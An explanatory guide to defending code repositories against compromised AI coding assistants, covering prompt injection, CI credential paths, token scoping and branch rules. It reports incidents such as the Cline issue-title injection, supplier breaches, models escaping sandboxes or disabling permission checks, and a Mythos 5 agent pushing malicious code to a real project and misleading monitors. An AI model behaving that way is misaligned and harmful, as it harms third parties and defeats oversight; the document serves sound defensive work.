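# Defence in depth for AI assistants with write access to code repositories

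## What write access means and why one defence is not enough

An AI coding assistant is an AI model with tools that let it read code, run commands and propose or make changes in a repository, where a software team keeps its code. Companies increasingly let these assistants change code as well as read it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that its staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company said it would have refused this outright a year earlier.

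An assistant with that much access can do great harm if somebody steers it or it goes wrong on its own. Defence in depth means putting several different safeguards between a fault and the harm it could cause, so that one failure is not enough to cause that harm. Security engineers relied on it long before AI. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on the security of AI agents, uses it to organise the defences it covers.

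### One bug fix, from first read to release

A hypothetical company has 40 repositories. Twenty-five are non-production, meaning no code, credential or automated job in them reaches customers or live systems. Another 12 hold internal tools, and 3 deploy to customers. Staff start 5,000 assistant sessions a month, which produce about 1,000 proposed changes.

A customer complains that the tax on an invoice is wrong by a penny. A developer writes this up as an issue (a tracked note about a problem) in the billing repository, one of the three that deploy, and assigns it to the assistant. The assistant starts its session with a token, a credential that lets a program act on a service with stated permissions. The token determines which repositories the assistant can read and which it can change, whatever anyone tells it.

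The assistant copies the repository, which holds the project's files and the history of every change to them. It reads the issue, the project's introductory README file, the billing code and the tests. Different people wrote these texts, some of them perhaps outside the company, and all the texts are now part of the model's input.

Next the assistant opens a branch, a separate line of development that doesn't affect the main one. It corrects two lines, runs the tests and records the result as a commit, a saved set of changes with an author, a time and a message. All of this happens in the assistant's own copy. It first uses its write access when it pushes the branch to the shared repository.

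It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for checks and approval before anyone merges it into the main branch. The push also starts CI (continuous integration), the automated jobs that build, test and sometimes release code when a repository changes. These jobs run the code the assistant has just written on another machine, often with their own tokens. An unapproved branch can therefore have effects, and their severity depends on what the CI tokens permit.

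The main branch is protected, meaning it accepts only changes that meet set rules. Here, the tests must pass and a second person must approve the change. A colleague reads the two changed lines and approves them. The merge starts a release job, which holds a token for the live billing system, and the next invoice is correct.

Write access is permission to change a repository's branches, files, releases, issues or settings. The consequences vary widely depending on which of these the assistant can change. Permission to push a branch lets it propose a tax correction, while permission to change settings could let it remove the rule that a colleague must approve that correction.

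### Three routes to a compromised assistant

A compromised assistant is one that acts against its owner's interests, whether because of an attacker, a breached supplier or its own misbehaviour.

Outside attackers mainly use prompt injection, which means placing text where the assistant will read it and wording it so that the assistant takes it as instructions. In the invoice example, the text could be in the issue or the README. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to get text to the model. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents and found that all of them fed trusted and untrusted material into the same context, the running text from which a model works. Those were general-purpose agents, which the researchers consider more exposed than coding assistants, but a coding assistant also has to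 read other people's text to do its job. Vetting the connector to a code-hosting service does not help much against prompt injection because, as Anthropic points out, a connector that passes every malware check can still load a README that contains injected instructions.

A breach can also begin with a supplier. The assistant depends on the company that runs the model, the makers of its tools and the software packages it installs. An attacker who compromises any of these reaches the assistant through something its owner has already approved. Kim and colleagues list malicious packages, tools with hostile instructions in their descriptions, and models with hidden backdoors. They rate attacks from inside the agent as the most severe but the least practical. Tools that run on a supplier's servers are a more everyday problem, because the supplier can change how they behave at any time after the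 owner approves them. With a locally installed tool, the owner can inspect the code and pin the version.

An assistant can misbehave without an attacker. Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the assistant can reach) to finish a task they had properly been given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes rare cases from the company's internal use. The model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes overstating what the user had authorised, and very rarely it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. It did so to complete the user's task, and these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If each of the invented company's 5,000 monthly sessions involved 100 completions,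 even a rate of 0.01% would mean 50 such events a month, most of them probably harmless.

Newer models break out of sandboxes less often. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary work, where few tasks require an escape. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic thinks makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The danger extends beyond artificial scenarios, since Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests, according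 to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 also submitted malicious code to a real software project.

### Why better training does not settle the matter

If developers could train models never to obey injected text and never to overstep, many other defences would be unnecessary. Progress has been fast. In May 2026 Anthropic reported how often attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security-testing firm. The success rate was about 0.1% on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

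The gap between those figures is about what repetition alone would produce. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.06%, which rounds to 0.1%, a hundred attempts give a 5.8% chance. An outsider who can file issues can keep filing them, so the single-attempt figure applies only to an attacker who stops after one try.

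In September, results were better still on a different Gray Swan benchmark, built from 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% after 15. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. But scores on this benchmark change when the attacks change. In July, the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The test set-up had changed in other ways too, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.

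Testing a model against a fixed list of known attacks also reveals little about how it would handle an opponent who invents new ones. Gray Swan therefore built an automated attacker that improves by trial, and in September Anthropic published results from a stronger version of it. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded in 57% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The share of successful attempts fell to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Against Opus 5 it succeeded at least once in all 40, with or without probes. In late July, less than six weeks before these results were published, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had called Opus 5 very hard to prompt inject, as the software developer Simon Willison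 (2026) recorded.

These results overstate the risk to a typical company. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was then tested on, while a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. In the Fable 5.1 test, every successful attack came through an older model, Opus 4.8, which receives requests that a safety filter flags as possible hacking. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But buyers get both models, so the filter, which was meant to reduce a different danger, increased their exposure to these attacks.

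Suppose that one in a hundred of the invented company's sessions, or 50 a month, contains a hostile text. The company should expect one compromised session in about 20 months if 0.1% of attempts succeed, and six or seven every month if 13% do. Its true rate is probably well below the higher estimate, but nobody can say how far below, because it depends on who attacks and how hard they try.

Results also depend on where the assistant works. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that in a graphical interface without safeguards, 200 attempts broke through 78.6% of the time. Gains against injection also need not extend to other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test but refused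 openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That matters because an attacker who takes over an employee's account can make such requests directly.

Sometimes the model has nothing suspicious to notice. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs, and a human contractor would probably have done the same. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, training the model to obey its user more faithfully would not have helped.

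According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the company reported that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, and that it had trained its own automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests no longer revealed.

### Lowering the chance and limiting the damage

Risk depends on how likely a compromise is and how much harm would follow. The most damage a compromised assistant could do with the access it has is called its blast radius. Better models make a compromise less likely, but they tend to enlarge the blast radius because people give more capable assistants more tasks and more access.

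Training, injection probes and supplier vetting lower the chance of compromise. Narrow tokens and isolation limit the damage, however the compromise happened. If the assistant fixing the invoice holds a token that can change all 40 repositories and their settings, one poisoned issue threatens everything the company ships. If the token can push only to unprotected branches of the billing repository, and the CI jobs for those branches hold no powerful credentials, the same issue produces a bad branch that somebody has to delete, even though the model is just as susceptible to the injection.

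Limits can also be either hard or probabilistic. A system outside the model enforces a hard limit, so a token without permission for a repository fails every time, however persuasive the text that prompted the attempt. A probabilistic limit relies on judgement, so it sometimes fails. Written rules such as "never touch the release settings" are probabilistic limits, although they look like prohibitions. Pirch and colleagues observe that only the model applies such rules, so text that arrives later can override them. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted party, as operating systems treat a user, and having something else check its every action.

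Automated and human reviewers are probabilistic as well. The automated reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. Claude Code's users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as the requests piled up.

Hard limits are not enough on their own. Somebody has to configure them, and the software that enforces them can have flaws. At Anthropic, the widely used isolation tools held up, but a component the company had written itself let data out through an approved address. More fundamentally, a hard limit permits good and bad changes alike if they are of the kind it allows. The invented company wants the assistant to alter tax calculations, and any token that allows a correct two-line change also allows one that quietly overcharges customers. A tighter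 token would block the correct change too, so a person or a model has to read the change and judge it.

The layers therefore have to be used together, and they give the most protection when they fail for different reasons. A monitor (a program, often another AI model, that examines the assistant's actions and raises alerts) adds little if the text that manipulated the assistant also manipulates the monitor. The table lists the main layers for an assistant with write access.

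| Layer | Kind of limit | What it stops | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training and injection probes | Probabilistic | Most known injections and many careless actions | A persistent attacker; harmful requests that come from a legitimate user |
| Narrow tokens and protected branches | Hard | Changes to repositories, branches and settings outside the permission | Harmful changes within the permission |
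| Non-production repositories | Hard | Any direct path from the assistant's work to customers | Harm after somebody copies the code into a live product |
| Sandbox | Hard | Access to files, programs and network addresses outside it | Misuse of whatever it allows; flaws in the sandbox itself |
| Checks before merge and release | A hard gate that relies on judgement | Changes that fail a test or that a reviewer recognises as harmful | Harmful changes that pass the tests and look ordinary |
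| Monitoring | Probabilistic | Further damage once an alert leads to action | Damage before the alert; harmful actions that resemble normal work |
| Access widened in stages | Hard at each stage | Large losses from an assistant with a short record | An assistant that behaves well until it has wider access |

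## Mapping what a compromised assistant could reach

Teams need to know what a compromised assistant could reach before they can limit the damage. The permissions on the assistant's token are a poor guide because they leave out the CI jobs that run the assistant's code with their own tokens, the suppliers with access to the same repositories, and whatever an assistant with an internet connection can do without a token. An access map is a written record that includes all of these. For each repository, it lists what the assistant reads, which credentials it could obtain, what it can do, and who runs the result.

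### Four lists

The map should start with a list of everything the assistant reads and who can change each item. Code, README files and issues are obvious, but people more often forget command output, web pages, the text inside installed packages, tool descriptions, and notes from earlier sessions. A private repository can still contain text from outsiders. If staff paste customers' emails into its issues, any customer can put text in front of the assistant.

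The next step is to list the credentials the assistant could reach, in this order: its own token; anything on the machine where it runs, such as saved passwords, configuration files or a developer's cloud login; and the credentials of every CI job it can start or influence. Each entry includes what the credential permits, who issued it, where it is stored and an identifying mark, so that somebody can revoke exactly that one in an emergency.

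The list of actions should cover everything the assistant can do without another person's approval, including pushing a branch, opening a pull request, commenting, changing a label, starting a job, running a command and contacting a web address. Small actions matter because some of them start automated jobs.

The last step is to follow each change to the people and systems that run the code next. These may include a CI machine, a colleague who tries out the branch, another repository that imports the code, a customer, or an automated scanner. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests, security scanners installed a malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, which exposed credentials that gave access to a security vendor's database.

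Together the lists form a graph, with an arrow from A to B wherever control of A gives some control over B or reveals a credential that does. The blast radius is everything the assistant can reach by following the arrows, in any number of steps. Tracing forwards from the assistant is thorough but slow. It is often quicker to start with the few credentials that could do the most damage and trace backwards to the jobs that hold them and then to whoever can influence what those jobs run. A path ends at a check that the assistant cannot influence, but the map should still note what lies behind the check in case it fails.

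### How CI widens access

CI jobs have their own tokens because some of them, such as release jobs, need credentials to do their work. But anyone who can change what a job runs can also use its credentials, even though these aren't listed among that person's own permissions.

The most direct way to change a CI job is to edit its workflow file, which sits in the repository and specifies the commands to run and the credentials to supply. If CI uses the branch's version of this file, an assistant that can edit it on a branch can give the job new commands. Forbidding edits to workflow files helps less than it seems to, because most jobs also run the project's tests and build scripts, so editing a test can also change what the CI machine does.

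Adding a dependency, an outside package that the project uses, can have a similar effect. Many package managers run a package's installation script as soon as they download it, so an assistant can run a stranger's program in a job that holds a token by adding one line to the list of dependencies.

Jobs also affect one another through whatever they share. A cache keeps files from one run to save time on the next, and a job that loads a cached file relies on whichever job stored it. Long-lived CI machines link jobs in the same way if one job can leave files there for another.

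Many CI services withhold credentials from jobs triggered by an outsider's pull request. An assistant's jobs usually do get credentials, because the assistant pushes branches to the company's own repository and the CI service treats it as an insider. For each job, the map therefore needs to record what starts it, whose version of the code it runs, which credentials it holds and what it shares with other jobs.

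### From an issue title to a software release

On 21 December 2025 the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added a CI job in which Claude read and sorted each new issue in the project's public GitHub repository. The company's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), describes the job's permissions, almost all of which looked modest on their own. Its token could read the repository and write to issues, but not push code. However, Claude could run shell commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue for it to read. Rizwan considers this equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

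The sorting job ran on the main branch, so it shared a cache with the jobs that published Cline's nightly test releases. Anyone who took control of the sorting job could therefore influence the release jobs, which held credentials for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions. Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that the registries' credential models gave these nightly credentials the same access as the credentials for production releases.

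Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act on the report. Someone else seems to have been probing the same job by the end of January. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline based on public GitHub records, lists test issues from an account it attributes to the attacker. Khan disclosed the flaw publicly on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the job, which had been open to the public for 50 days.

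Cline then began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not include the exposed one. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), quoting the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people affected may be lower, since automated jobs download packages too.

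The unauthorised version differed from the genuine one only in its version number and one added installation command, which installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent, on the user's machine. Rizwan therefore rates the harm as low. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish a destructive program, so the potential damage was much greater than the actual damage.

Two boundaries limited what the attacker could reach. The sorting job could not push code, and Cline found no unauthorised change to its source. Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors had a separate repository and separate publishing credentials, which the attacker could not reach by this route. A separate cache for the release jobs would have blocked the route that Khan found. Cline has since stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing credentials, and has given up long-lived npm tokens. After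 replacing a credential, it now tests the old one to confirm that it no longer works.

### What a supplier's breach adds to the map

A company's map has to include the access it has granted to suppliers, even though it doesn't control their machines. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at the security firm Kudelski Security began with one pull request and ended up running code on CodeRabbit's production servers. They obtained CodeRabbit's secrets, which gave them read and write access to 1 million repositories, some of them private.

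CodeRabbit learned of the flaw in January 2025, seven months before Kudelski published the details. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* credits the researchers with allowing the company to fix the flaw before anyone could exploit it maliciously.

Those customers were exposed even if they had made no mistake in their own CI, because they had given a reviewing tool permission to act on their repositories, and one supplier's servers held that permission for all of them. They might also have thought the tool only read code, since they bought it for reviews. The map should record what each tool is permitted to do, including whether it can change files or only comment on them.

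Qodo, another supplier of AI code review, had a similar flaw. Amiet (2026), in *How We Exploited Qodo*, reports obtaining an administrator's key to the company's cloud account and running code on the server behind its GitHub app. A malicious attacker could then have gained write access to customers' repositories. Both cases are good evidence of how far a breach would spread, but because they are researchers' demonstrations, they provide little evidence of how often criminals manage one.

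Suppose a company gives a review tool write access to all 40 of its repositories, three of which deploy to customers. An attacker who breaches the tool's supplier could then reach those three. The protected main branch still requires a second person's approval, which should stop a direct change. But if the tool's own approval is configured to count, the attacker could both propose a change and approve it. An ordinary list of permissions would show proposing and approving as separate entries, and neither would look unusual.

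### An agent with no permission to write

In July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project without write access to its repository. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was running a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access.

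AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not support a ranking of the two models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions.

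One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the actions. It spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a public project, on the mistaken theory that an automatic update would carry the code onto a machine inside the exercise. It opened a pull request, as any GitHub user can, and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. If the maintainer had merged it, the code would have compromised everyone developing the project. The project's release job would then have passed the code to anyone who downloaded the installers.

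A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

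This agent's reach came almost entirely from its internet connection, which a map of credentials alone would have missed. AISI had provided the connection so that agents could download tools, and did not anticipate that one would use it against real people. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider the decision as models became more capable. An access map should therefore describe everything a permission allows, whatever the reason for granting it, and it needs revision whenever the model or its permissions change.

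The agent also planted hidden instructions for the coding assistants of outside projects, and one agent left public messages that later agents in the same exercise found and used. So any list of who can write what an assistant reads has to cover other assistants, including earlier sessions of the same assistant.

AISI's follow-up research in October gives a reason to include on the map even the actions that a well-trained model should know not to take. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers also edited the summary to state that the target was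 a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor that relies on what the model states. Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the behaviour for that reason, although it expects that its safeguards as a whole would have caught it.

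Models differ a good deal in how often they begin such an attack. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the original run from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13% of the time. But choosing another supplier does not remove the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. In September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software through the people or components that supply it) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

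The conditions were unusual because AISI had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. However, the agent sometimes overstepped even with the right instructions. All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, so nobody knows how often an assistant fixing invoices would do anything comparable. A low rate would justify dealing with other entries on the map first, but not removing this one. AISI (2026) now applies the same principle to its own test environments, which it says must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

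### Sorting the 40 repositories

The invented company cannot study all 40 repositories in equal detail, so it begins by sorting them into tiers. The tier depends on the worst harm that anything downstream of a repository could do:

- **Tier 1, non-production:** the harm stops at development work.
- **Tier 2, internal:** the harm can reach the company's staff and internal systems.
- **Tier 3, deploying:** the harm can reach customers.

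The company first sorts its repositories by name and description, counting 28 as non-production, 9 as internal and 3 as deploying to production (billing, the customer website and the mobile app). It then traces where each repository's code and credentials are used, and finds that three of the 28 belong in the internal tier. A design experiment has a CI job that can publish to the company's internal package store. A collection of sample data includes scripts that an internal reporting tool downloads and runs every night. An old demonstration runs its jobs on the same long-lived machine as an internal tool. Moving these three leaves 25 non-production repositories, 12 internal ones and 3 that deploy.

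The company nearly has to add a fourth repository, its shared build scripts, to tier 3. The scripts count as an internal tool, but the billing release job has been downloading their latest version on every run, so a change to them could reach customers without any change to the billing repository. The company sets the release job to use one fixed version. New scripts now reach billing only when somebody updates the version number in that job through a pull request that a colleague has to approve, so the scripts can stay in tier 2.

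The table gives the access map for one repository from each tier, before the company has tightened anything else.

| | Invoice-layout prototype (tier 1) | Sales dashboard (tier 2) | Billing (tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the assistant reads | Four designers; authors of public packages | Sales staff; customers whose emails they paste into issues; authors of public packages | Developers; customers whose complaints become issues; authors of public packages |
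| Credentials the assistant holds | One token for branches, pull requests and issues in all 40 repositories | The same token | The same token |
| Credentials it could reach through the repository's CI | None | Read access to internal sales figures | Test billing system, from any branch; live billing system, through a shared cache |
| What it can do without approval | Push branches, edit issues, start test jobs | The same | The same |
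| Who runs the result | Designers, in a disposable preview | 60 sales staff, on work laptops | The live billing system, for every customer |
| Worst outcome through this repository | Lost prototype work | Leaked sales figures; control of staff laptops | Wrong charges; leaked payment details |

A repository's tier does not indicate how exposed it is to outsiders. Customers can put text in front of the assistant as easily through the sales dashboard as through billing, even though they never see the dashboard. The dashboard stays in tier 2 only as long as nobody who can approve billing changes runs it on their laptop. If one of them did, a compromised dashboard could lead to an approved change in billing, and the dashboard's repository would belong in tier 3.

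The token is the most serious entry in the prototype's column. Access to the prototype alone could at worst lead to lost work, but a session there has the same token as a session in billing. Suppose that 400 of the 5,000 monthly sessions work on the three deploying repositories. The other 4,600 can also push branches to those repositories. If 50 sessions a month include a hostile text, as assumed earlier, all 50 have access to billing, although only about four of them work on a deploying repository.

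In billing, the most serious entry is the cache. The company's CI service uses one cache for all the repository's jobs, so the tests on a new branch share stored files with the release job, much as Cline's jobs did. Requiring a colleague to approve every merge does not protect the cache, because the tests run as soon as the assistant pushes. Until the company gives the tests and the release job separate caches, an unapproved branch could reach the token for the live billing system.

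## Limiting credentials, repositories and branches

Separate caches would close one path to the live billing system, but every session would still hold a token for all 40 repositories. To replace that token, the company must decide whose identity the assistant uses, which repositories it may read and write, what it may do there, how long each token lasts and who may start a session. Branch rules then limit what even a valid token allows. The code-hosting service enforces all of these as hard limits.

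### Whose identity the assistant uses

The quickest option is a developer's personal access token, a credential that lets software act as that developer. It needs no new account and often no administrator. But it may last for months, the activity log records everything the assistant does under the developer's name, and the token can permit actions the developer never intended. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* gives the example of an agent that uses such a token to create a public repository and copy private material into it.

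Personal tokens can also undermine approval rules. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but if attackers compromise two developers' assistants, one assistant can propose a change in the first developer's name and the other can approve it in the second's. The repository then records that both developers agreed to the change, although neither has seen it.

A machine account is an ordinary user account that a company creates for the assistant alone. This keeps the assistant's work separate from everyone else's in the log and lets an administrator disable the account without locking out an employee. But the account still relies on a password and long-lived tokens, and such accounts tend to gain access over the years because adding another repository is easier than creating a second account. A machine account makes most sense when the hosting service has no better option.

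An installed app is an integration that administrators add to chosen repositories with chosen permissions. On GitHub, the app uses a private key to request tokens that expire after an hour. Each token can cover fewer repositories and permissions than the app does. For most companies this is the best of the three options. According to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot apre agli agenti autonomi*, services built on GitHub's Copilot assistant can now send it requests as an installed app, without an employee's credentials. Developers have to configure the software to use the app's credentials, or it may fall back on those of a signed-in user. Administrators can cut off access by suspending the app, but this also stops anything else that relies on it, so each app should serve one purpose.

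*Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* points out that apps have a gap too, because their credentials do not restrict access to public repositories, which any logged-in user can reach. A compromised assistant could therefore send private code to a stranger's public repository. Preventing this requires network rules, which are part of the sandbox.

### Repositories, permissions and lifetime

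A session should normally have access only to the repository its task concerns. Developers often ask for more in case the assistant needs context, and sometimes it does need to read a second repository. It then needs a separate, read-only token, because a GitHub app's token carries the same permissions in every repository it covers. A single token would let the assistant write to the second repository as well.

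To fix the invoice, the assistant needs permission to read and change files on a branch, open a pull request and read the issue, but not to change settings, read stored secrets or edit other people's issues. GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, a guide to running assistants in its CI service, notes that any permission a workflow does not list defaults to none.

Some permissions are broader than they sound. On GitHub, permission to push a branch also allows publishing a release and merging a pull request that meets the branch rules. Editing workflow files requires a separate permission. Without it, the assistant cannot push a changed workflow file to any branch, which is a firmer limit than asking a reviewer to look out for such changes.

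An approval step in the user interface may not limit an assistant's permissions. GitHub Issues lets an assistant suggest changes to issues and wait for a person to accept them. GitHub (2026) describes these approvals as a convenience and warns that they are not a security control, because an assistant with permission to change issues can apply its changes directly. A company that wants every change reviewed has to withhold that permission from the assistant and have another component apply the approved changes.

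Short-lived tokens mainly protect against theft. In the Cline case, someone used the exposed npm token eight days after the flaw became public. A one-hour token would have expired by then, although an attacker who controlled the job could still have used it immediately. Tasks that take longer than an hour need new tokens. The component that issues them should run outside the session and check that the task is still in progress, so that a compromised assistant cannot keep renewing its own access.

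### Who may start the assistant

Anyone with a GitHub account could start Cline's sorting job by opening an issue. GitHub's Agentic Workflows let teams describe jobs for a coding assistant in plain English and run them in CI. By default, only people with write access or higher can start most of these workflows, and GitHub's guide describes opening them to everyone in a public repository as high risk. The feature became generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*), so many more teams now have to decide who can start them.

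Checking who starts a session does not show who wrote the text that the assistant will read. If a developer assigns a customer's complaint to the assistant, the session passes the check even though the customer wrote the text. Trigger rules stop outsiders from starting sessions at will, which matters when an attacker's chances rise with every attempt. They protect much less against hostile text that a member of staff passes on in good faith.

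Scheduled jobs and jobs triggered by other jobs need separate attention because no person starts each run. According to GitHub's guide, its role checks skip both. For every automatic trigger, the owner should therefore work out who could cause it to run and whose text it would pass to the assistant.

### Rules for branches and files

Since the permission to push a branch also allows merging, the main branch needs its own protection rules. The first rule forbids direct pushes, so every change arrives through a pull request. It should apply to administrators too, and the assistant's identity must not appear on any list of exceptions. If creating a tag (a name attached to one version of the code) starts a release job, the company needs a similar rule for tags. Otherwise the assistant could start a release without touching the main branch.

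The second rule requires named checks, such as tests and security scans, to pass on the version that will be merged. If somebody adds a commit afterwards, the checks have to run again. An assistant that can edit the tests can weaken them, which would make a pass less trustworthy.

The third rule requires approval from someone other than the requester. An ordinary ban on approving one's own work does not ensure this when the assistant has its own identity, because the app is then the pull request's author and the developer who requested the change can still approve it. One person, or an attacker using that person's account, could therefore request a harmful change and approve it. Requiring two approvals on the assistant's pull requests solves this, because at least one must come from somebody else. New commits should also cancel earlier approvals, or the assistant could add something after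 the reviewer has finished.

The rule must also specify whether automated approvals count. When GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop CI jobs from satisfying the approval requirement, it let such approvals count by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Organisations that date from that time should check their setting. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's review count as a required approval. The option is off by default, and repository administrators can confine it to certain file paths. If a company turns it on for changes that Copilot also wrote, one supplier provides both the author and the approver, the same combination that made a breached review tool such as CodeRabbit's so dangerous.

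Finally, changes to some files need approval from a named owner, usually a small team that understands them. GitHub and similar services support this with a file that lists who must approve changes to which paths. These rules should cover workflow files, dependency lists and release scripts, because each can change what code runs with access to a CI credential. They should also cover the assistant's instruction files, because a bad line added in one session can affect every later one.

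Instruction files are the easiest to overlook because they look like documentation. GitHub's guide recommends reviewing prompt templates and rule files like code. The list of owners should also have an owner. Otherwise, the assistant could propose removing a path from the list, and any colleague could approve the change.

If one in ten of the invented company's 1,000 monthly pull requests touches a file on the list, the owners have about 100 extra approvals a month, or about five per working day, which a few people can manage. If the list grew to cover half the code, the owners would probably start approving changes without reading them.

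All these rules take effect at the merge, which is too late to protect the credentials of CI jobs that start on a push. The company has to remove credentials from jobs that run on unapproved branches or make those jobs wait for a person's approval.

### How GitHub limits its Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, an assistant that works in the background on GitHub's own service, is a useful example because GitHub documents both the risks it expects and the limits it sets.

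Only people with write access can give the agent work, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) added the condition that the agent changes a pull request only when such a person mentions it by name, so reviewers can discuss its work without the agent taking their remarks as orders. Text from outsiders can still reach the agent through an issue that a member of staff assigns, and GitHub lists hidden messages in such issues as a risk. GitHub filters out hidden characters and comments that do not show on the page, but this does not remove visible hostile text.

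GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can push to only one branch. This is usually a new branch that GitHub creates for the task, with a name beginning "copilot/". If somebody mentions the agent on an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes only the first case, so a company that watches only branches with that prefix would miss some of the agent's changes. The agent cannot run git push itself and instead uses a simple push operation that GitHub provides, which leaves a compromised agent with fewer ways to misuse the credential.

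The agent delivers its work as a draft pull request, which it cannot mark as ready for review, approve or merge. The person who asked for the change cannot approve it either, which solves the problem of the third rule without a second approval. GitHub records Copilot as the author of each commit and the requester as co-author, and adds a link to the session's log.

GitHub also holds CI jobs on the agent's changes until a person with write access approves the run. It introduced this hold in April 2025, using the same mechanism as for changes from outside contributors (GitHub, 2025). By contrast, CI treats most assistants as insiders. GitHub also keeps the secrets stored for CI out of the agent's own sessions, but without the hold the agent could try to reach them by changing what a job runs. For the same reason, GitHub tells reviewers to look especially carefully for changes to workflow files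 before they approve the run.

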